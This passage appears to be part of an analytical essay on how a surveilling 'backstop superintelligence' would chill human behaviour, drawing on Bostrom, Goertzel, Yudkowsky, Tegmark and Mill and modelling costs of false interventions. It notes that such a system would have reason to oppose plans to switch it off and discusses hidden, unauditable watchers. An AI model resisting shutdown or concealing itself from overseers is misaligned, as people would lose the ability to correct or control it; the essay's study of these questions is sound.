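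Most of the evidence fits this pattern. People spoke freely to interviewers and diaries that could do nothing to them, while students who could fail a course kept still. The Zoom experiments fit it badly, because the students had almost nothing to lose and still did worse under the supposed AI. Unlike the diary writers, they also had not been asked whether they wanted an AI. Shi and colleagues likewise found that people rated support from an AI above support from a human only if they had chosen the AI beforehand.

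The studies of disclosure are a poor guide to how people behave under automated surveillance imposed on them, such as message scanning or the facial recognition that Chinese cities use to police protest. People rarely choose to be surveilled. They also know that they are addressing a chatbot when they confide in it, whereas a program that scans messages reads words meant for someone else.

An experiment could separate embarrassment from the fear of being misread by inviting people to ask a chatbot lawful but awkward questions. It would randomly vary whether a person or a program reviews the conversation, and whether the reviewer can dock their pay. If embarrassment matters more, people should ask fewer questions when a person is reviewing, even one who can't dock their pay. If the fear of being misread matters more, they should ask the fewest when a program can dock their pay.

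## What a backstop superintelligence would discourage

No backstop superintelligence exists, so we can only infer its effects from how people behave under police, employers, neighbours, gods and software. The inference is shaky because the human watchers missed most of what people did, and people knew it.

### How much each proposal would have to see

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described near-total monitoring in 2019, in connection with his vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis is roughly that some future invention could make mass destruction so easy that civilisation would not survive without much stronger policing or world government. Threats of punishment would not be enough, because a few people would go ahead even if certain of arrest. The authorities would have to stop them while they were still preparing.

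Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could question the wearer or send a drone. Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names unless they were needed for an investigation. Bostrom did not say whether the world should build such a system. Its AI is not a superintelligence, but the monitoring is about as broad as a backstop could need.

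In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Goertzel proposed a machine as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to online and physical surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its job would be to keep people safe for up to 200 years while they worked out how to build something smarter, then hand over control. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that most people would firmly oppose if they knew of it in advance.

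Goertzel compares the machine to an intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps, so it would have to watch research especially closely. He calls the idea odious but thinks the alternatives may be worse. He also considers the objection that someone might find a fatal flaw after the machine was running, when nobody could undo the mistake, and answers only "Oops."

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a "Sysop", an AI that would act as an operating system for the whole solar system. Yudkowsky hoped it would be "utterly unobtrusive" on Earth, but it would still stop anyone from building an AI that could suffer and tormenting it on a home computer. In a footnote, he pictures a man who can do whatever he likes with his own property until he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, and his equipment returns an "illegal operation"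 error. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines a superintelligence that sets up better rules and then fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were".

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises two guardians from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* that interfere even less. A "gatekeeper" intervenes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence. A "protector god" knows essentially everything, intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their lives, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. An exchange in *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* includes a similar suggestion for an AI that enforces hard limits, above all on building rival AIs, and leaves people plenty of freedom within them.

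How much a backstop superintelligence has to see depends on what it is supposed to prevent. If making a plague required a rare machine, it could watch those machines and ignore nearly everyone. If someone could make a bomb from glass, metal and batteries, it would have to watch everyone who owned those materials. A gatekeeper might need to monitor only large computers, unless small ones became powerful enough to build a superintelligence. To protect digital minds from cruelty, the Sysop would have to look inside every computer on Earth. Giving a superintelligence one more harm to prevent could therefore extend surveillance from a few laboratories to every home.

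### The decision rule when nothing escapes notice

If people are certain that the watcher sees everything, p equals 1 and the decision rule becomes

b > fL + s

In the earlier example, the answer to the woman's search is worth $100 to her, and she could lose $50,000. Assuming she doesn't mind being seen, she goes ahead if she believes the watcher misjudges one such search in 10,000, because her average loss is $5. If she believes it misjudges one in 100, her average loss is $500, and she closes the page.

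A person deciding whether to act under surveillance responds to the error rate she expects, whatever the true rate is. So a nearly perfect watcher that people distrust would chill them more than a careless one they trust.

Her beliefs could be wrong because newspapers would report the watcher's mistakes but not the searches that caused no trouble. Suppose a billion people each make one such search a year, and the watcher misjudges one in 10,000. It would wrongly intervene 100,000 times a year, or about 270 times a day. Newspapers could print a new case every morning, and readers could easily conclude that mistakes were common, even though 999.9 million searches a year caused no trouble.

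A watcher that sees everything does have one advantage over one that sees only some things. When an agency records only some searches, a person who hears nothing can't tell whether anyone saw hers. If she knows the watcher saw them all, hearing nothing is evidence that it judges well. Suppose she starts with an estimate of one mistake in 100 searches and holds it as firmly as if she had seen 100 searches, one of which went wrong. After 400 more searches without trouble, her estimate falls to one in 500, her break-even point. After 900 in total, it falls to one in 1,000, and the expected cost of a search is $50.

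Few people ask hundreds of alarming questions, though, and someone who thinks the rate is one in 100 won't ask even one. She would have to learn the actual rate from other people's experience or from figures she trusted.

The size of the loss matters as much as the error rate. If the watcher only blocks an act, as with Yudkowsky's error message, a mistake does little harm. The table shows what a search would cost the woman on average, and she gives it up wherever that cost is above $100.

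| Error rate she believes in | A mistake blocks the search (loss of $200) | A mistake leads to an investigation (loss of $5,000) | A mistake costs her job (loss of $50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.02 | $0.50 | $5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.20 | $5 | $50 |
| 1 in 100 | $2 | $50 | $500 |
| 1 in 10 | $20 | $500 | $5,000 |

A watcher that made many mistakes would hardly discourage people from acting if it only blocked acts and never punished them. But the loss from a mistaken block grows with the size of the project. Blocking a search wastes a minute, while closing a laboratory by mistake might waste ten years of work.

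Mistaken beliefs about the rules have a similar effect. In the model by Daymude and colleagues, a person defies an authority that punishes all infractions equally only if her boldness exceeds the severity of punishment divided by 1 minus the tolerance. Their scale measures dissent, but suppose it measured how close an act comes to catastrophe, and that a backstop allowed everything up to 0.95. With a severity of 1.5, only someone with a boldness above 30 would cross the line, and few people would want to. But a virologist with a boldness of 3 whose work is at 0.8 will cut it back to 0.7 if she thinks that is the limit, even though the backstop allows her original work.

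### Penney's four factors

Penney's factors are observation, uncertainty, personal targeting, and power and authority. A backstop would observe more than any police force has, but observation affects people through their awareness of it, and they might rarely think about a watcher that had no visible cameras and seldom acted. Similarly, the Marrakesh shopkeepers seem to have needed the call to prayer to remind them of God.

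If the makers published a short list of forbidden acts and the machine kept to it, people would know more clearly what was forbidden than they do under most criminal codes. But a plotter would then know how far he could safely go, which gives the makers a reason to keep the limits vague. Goertzel's machine would also have to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its other goals. A chemist could not know in advance which technologies those were, and if the machine was as far beyond her as she is beyond a chimp, she might not understand the explanation.

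Because the system would watch everyone rather than single people out, most people should feel only slightly targeted personally. A virologist or a member of a secretive sect that ran its own laboratory would feel this much more strongly. A survey of the general public could therefore find almost no chilling effect even if those few people changed their lives.

Of Penney's four factors, power is the one a backstop would increase most, because nobody could sue it, outvote it or emigrate to escape it. Penney proposes a reform for each factor. When Hendrix asked whether the other three reforms could work without first limiting the power of governments and companies, Penney largely agreed that reform should begin there. People could not impose such a limit on a superintelligence once it was running, so its makers would have to build it in beforehand.

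The factors come without weights, so they can't be added up to predict how much people would hold back, though they are more useful for predicting which people would.

### The acts most at risk

Researchers who work close to a forbidden technology have the most to fear, because their work resembles preparation for a disaster. Suppose a virologist's main project is worth $400,000 to her and a side experiment is worth $2,000. She thinks each carries a 1% chance that the watcher would misread it and close her laboratory, at a cost to her of $500,000. The expected cost of each is therefore $5,000, so she keeps the project and drops the experiment. Her laboratory looks as busy as before, but nobody learns what the experiment would have shown.

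Under the gatekeeper, the same would apply to AI. According to Conn's summary, technological progress would be "forever stymied". Much of that loss would come from the ban itself. The chilling effect would be the additional loss from people giving up permitted work, such as better medical software, because they couldn't tell how close it came to the limit.

Security testers have permission to probe locks, software and supply chains for weaknesses, but their actions can look identical to an attack. Even if a superintelligence always knew the difference, testers who doubted that it did might avoid legitimate tests.

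Testing the backstop would be even harder. To find out whether it can miss a plot, someone would have to stage one and try to hide it, which would look very suspicious. Even if the makers authorised a team of testers, a watcher that sees everything would know the plot was a test. People would then have no independent way to learn how it handles real plots, and less reason to trust any published error rate.

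A backstop superintelligence would also discourage harmless but unusual ways of living that could be mistaken for preparations for an attack. Suppose a family moves to a remote farm, buys fertiliser in bulk, refuses visitors and throws away its phones. People planning an attack might do the same, so the family might imitate ordinary people to avoid a false alarm, like the disabled students who sat unnaturally still during proctored exams.

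A backstop that cared only about preventing catastrophes would have no reason to discourage criticism. It would have reason to oppose a plan to switch it off, because that would expose the world to the catastrophes it had been preventing. Critics could not be sure when their writing would count as such a plan, so the cautious ones might stop well short of organising. People considering a campaign would also wonder whether anyone else would dare to join, much like the prisoners in Jann and Schottmüller's model.

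In the simulations by Daymude and colleagues, bold populations often won tolerance because punishing them took a lot of resources. A superintelligence with an army of robots could punish people with almost no effort, so boldness would no longer protect anyone. But the simulated authority was set up to reduce dissent, and a backstop would have that goal only if its makers had given it or it had misread its instructions. The danger to critics therefore comes mostly from a flaw in the goals, and criticism is one way people might notice such a flaw.

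### Reasons to expect little change

A backstop would rarely intervene, and people get used to a watcher that does nothing, as the Finnish households did with the cameras in their homes. A generation that grew up with a backstop and had never met anyone it had stopped might think about it as little as people now think about air traffic control.

Many people fear other people more than they fear the state. They worry that an employer will see a post or a colleague will open a chat. If no human could ever read what the backstop saw, it would not add to those worries, and s might be close to zero, as it seemed to be for many people who chose to confide in chatbots.

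A backstop might also make people freer than they are now. As Yudkowsky writes in his footnote, "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness". Bostrom suggests that effective surveillance could create the trust needed for new kinds of social and economic activity to grow. A biologist who now keeps a method secret for fear of misuse could publish it. Cities could let residents run laboratories in their garages. Governments would have less reason for bans, licences and watch lists.

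Under the decision rule, a backstop would reduce the chilling effect only if it replaced other watchers. At the 5% chance of detection assumed earlier, an agency's surveillance makes the woman's search cost her $50 on average. With a backstop that she believed had an error rate of one in 10,000, the cost would fall to $5 if the agency closed and rise to $55 if the agency carried on.

The agency would not necessarily close. An ideal backstop would remove the best excuse for human surveillance, preventing plagues, but a government that watches its opponents to stay in power would still have the same reason to watch them.

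### Reasons to expect people to hold back

People who avoid surveillance today can usually do the same thing somewhere else, even if only at the kitchen table, which limits what they lose. Under a watcher that sees everything, they could only do it while watched or give it up. Even the Finnish households adjusted partly by keeping private things away from the sensors, so their calm is weak evidence of how people with no unwatched place would react.

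A permanent record is dangerous even if the backstop never makes a mistake. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each decade that its records will pass to rulers who punish people for old searches. Over the five decades the woman expects to live, that comes to about 5%. If those rulers had a one in ten chance of holding her search against her, and she would lose $50,000 if they did, her expected loss from the search is about $245, more than twice what the answer is worth to her. Goertzel's plan makes a change of rulers certain, since his machine must give way to a more intelligent one within 200 years. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also raises the possibility of a nanny that holds back superintelligence forever, and its records might last as long.

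Many people don't think fifty years ahead when they type a question. People whose group has already been harmed by old files, as many East Germans were, would worry more.

A superintelligence's overwhelming power affects how people imagine the loss, L. An ordinary employee can estimate how much a false accusation would harm her, because she knows people who have survived one. Nobody has experienced a mistake by a superintelligence, and no higher court could correct one. People who can't put a limit on L may avoid anything doubtful, however low they think f is.

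The last danger is that surveillance could hide changes in shared opinion. Ali and Bénabou's model implies that publicity makes it harder for an authority to learn when its people have changed their minds. Goertzel's machine is inhibited from acts that a strong majority would oppose, but this works only if it knows what the majority thinks. If people say what they imagine the machine would approve of, it could mistake their politeness for consent. A superintelligence might detect this, for example by noticing what people do when no one else is present. Humans would find it harder because they would hear only each other's careful remarks, so an outdated rule could survive for decades.

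### Mill on experiments in living

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) explains why such losses matter to people who never felt the urge to do anything unusual. Mill argued that because people are fallible, they need different ways of living as much as different opinions. As with speech, much of the benefit of trying an odd diet, household or belief goes to other people, who can see how it turns out and then copy or avoid it.

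A small chilling effect could therefore do a lot of harm. Suppose that one experiment in 500 produces something worth copying. If 1,000 households try something new, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. If fear of looking suspicious cuts the number to 100, the chance falls to 18%. The 900 households that gave up have each lost little, and the neighbours who might have copied a success don't know they have lost anything.

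Mill worried less about the law than about public opinion. He wrote that everyone in his day lived "as under the eye of a hostile and dreaded censorship". In his account, people asked what was usual for someone of their position instead of what they preferred, until it no longer occurred to them to want anything unusual. Mill thought public opinion had produced this full self-discipline without a tower or an inspector.

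His argument applies to a backstop only if people come to treat it like a disapproving neighbour. A machine that ignores everything except plagues does not judge anyone's marriage or diet. But people may not believe that something could know everything about them without judging them, as conformity theory would predict. They would also still have actual neighbours, whom a backstop would not make more tolerant.

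James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge who attacked *On Liberty* in 1873, objected that eccentricity is more often a sign of weakness than of strength. If so, a society might lose little when its eccentrics conform. But Mill's argument doesn't depend on most eccentrics being right, and in the example above 499 in 500 were wrong.

Mill accepted some kinds of monitoring. To help prevent poisonings without stopping people from buying poisons for innocent uses, he suggested that sellers keep a register of each buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the stated purpose. He took the principle from Bentham, who called it "preappointed evidence". Mill thought such a register would hardly hinder honest buyers but would make it much harder to misuse the poison without detection. He also warned that governments are far more likely to abuse their power to prevent crimes than their power to punish them,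 because almost any freedom can make some crime easier.

The register records one kind of purchase, in one place, for one purpose, whereas Bostrom's tags would record everything in case any of it mattered. By Mill's reasoning, the makers of a backstop would have to show that no system closer to the register would be enough.

### Choices about what the watcher sees and keeps

Bentham's inspector needed prisoners to feel watched because he could stop very little himself. A backstop superintelligence that can stop a plague in time is hardly any more effective when innocent people worry about it, so its makers could reduce the chilling effect without giving up much safety.

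The designers of a backstop could start by limiting what it collects. In Bernstein's study of a Chinese factory, curtains hid the workers while computers kept recording their output. Similarly, a backstop might monitor DNA synthesis machines, uranium and the largest computers, but ignore conversations. This approach fails once people can make something catastrophic from common materials. The designers would then have to choose between a higher risk and much more intrusive monitoring.

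Privacy tools offer a way to use information without exposing it. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Andrew Trask and his colleagues divide the problem into parts. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) explains these parts by comparing them to a letter. The last column applies them to a backstop.

| Part | In the letter | In a backstop |
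|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | An envelope keeps others from reading it | Software checks recordings that no person can open |
| Output privacy | The writer leaves out sensitive details | The system reports only "stop this" and reveals nothing else about the person |
| Input verification | A signature shows who wrote it | Nobody can forge a recording to frame a rival |
| Output verification | A wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it | Outsiders can confirm that the published program, and no other, produced the result |
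| Flow governance | Only the recipient can open the safe in which it travels | Rules fix who may change what the system looks for |

According to the 2023 paper, such tools let small organisations audit information they are not allowed to read. For a backstop, this could matter more than secrecy. Without seeing anyone's records, a citizens' group might check how often the system had wrongly intervened and publish a figure that people had reason to believe. Their belief in the figure lowers f in the decision rule.

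Verification would be hard, though, if the machine being audited was far more intelligent than the auditors and had perhaps designed the hardware they relied on. The tools also don't settle who may modify the system, a political question that *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* treats as a separate problem that remains after the others are solved. A backstop that looks only for plagues could later look for tax evasion if a government gained the right to change what it looks for.

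If the system deleted everything after a month, the woman's $245 fear of future rulers would nearly vanish. But a plotter might buy his equipment over two years, and if the earlier records were gone, the system could miss the pattern. The makers could keep records of a few dangerous goods for a long time, as with Mill's register, and delete everything else at once. They would still have to persuade people that the deletion was real, and even a genuine right to deletion made no difference in Hermstrüwer and Dickert's experiment.

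The makers would also have to decide whether people can read any of it, as the officers can in Bostrom's design. Suppose the software wrongly flagged each of the world's 8 billion people only once every ten years. Officers would then watch about 2.2 million innocent scenes a day. At ten minutes each, that would fill the shifts of about 46,000 officers, all strangers looking into people's homes. Without human reviewers, nobody could catch the machine's mistakes. As a compromise, a person stopped by the system could decide whether a human should review her case. She could then get a mistake corrected, and people who only feared embarrassment would not have to let anyone look.

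A hidden watcher, like the protector god, would have no chilling effect as long as nobody suspected it existed. But suppose the woman thinks there is a 30% chance that one does. It publishes no error rate, so she guesses that it misjudges one search in 100, and the search costs her $150 on average. An announced watcher with a believable error rate of one in 10,000 would cost her $5. A rumour could therefore chill her more than an open admission. If the secret came out, everyone would learn at once that all their earlier acts were on record, a far greater shock than the disclosures of June 2013. Until then, nobody could have agreed to the arrangement or objected to it.

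An announced watcher would not need to remind people constantly that it exists. Reminders seem to cause much of the reaction to surveillance, so an annual report of every intervention and every known mistake might inform people without keeping them on edge.

Finally, the makers could leave some rooms without sensors and let people enter them only without equipment, chemicals or computers. In Bostrom's design, by contrast, people may take off the tag only where other sensors can see them. Visitors to the unwatched rooms could confess, plan a strike or argue for switching the backstop off. Plotters could talk there too, but they would have to build anything outside, where the system would be watching.

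Such rooms would work only if many people used them for ordinary reasons. If hardly anyone did, entering one would look suspicious, and the critics who most needed the rooms would stay away. The makers could put one in every library and town hall and hold routine meetings there, so that a visit revealed nothing about the visitor.
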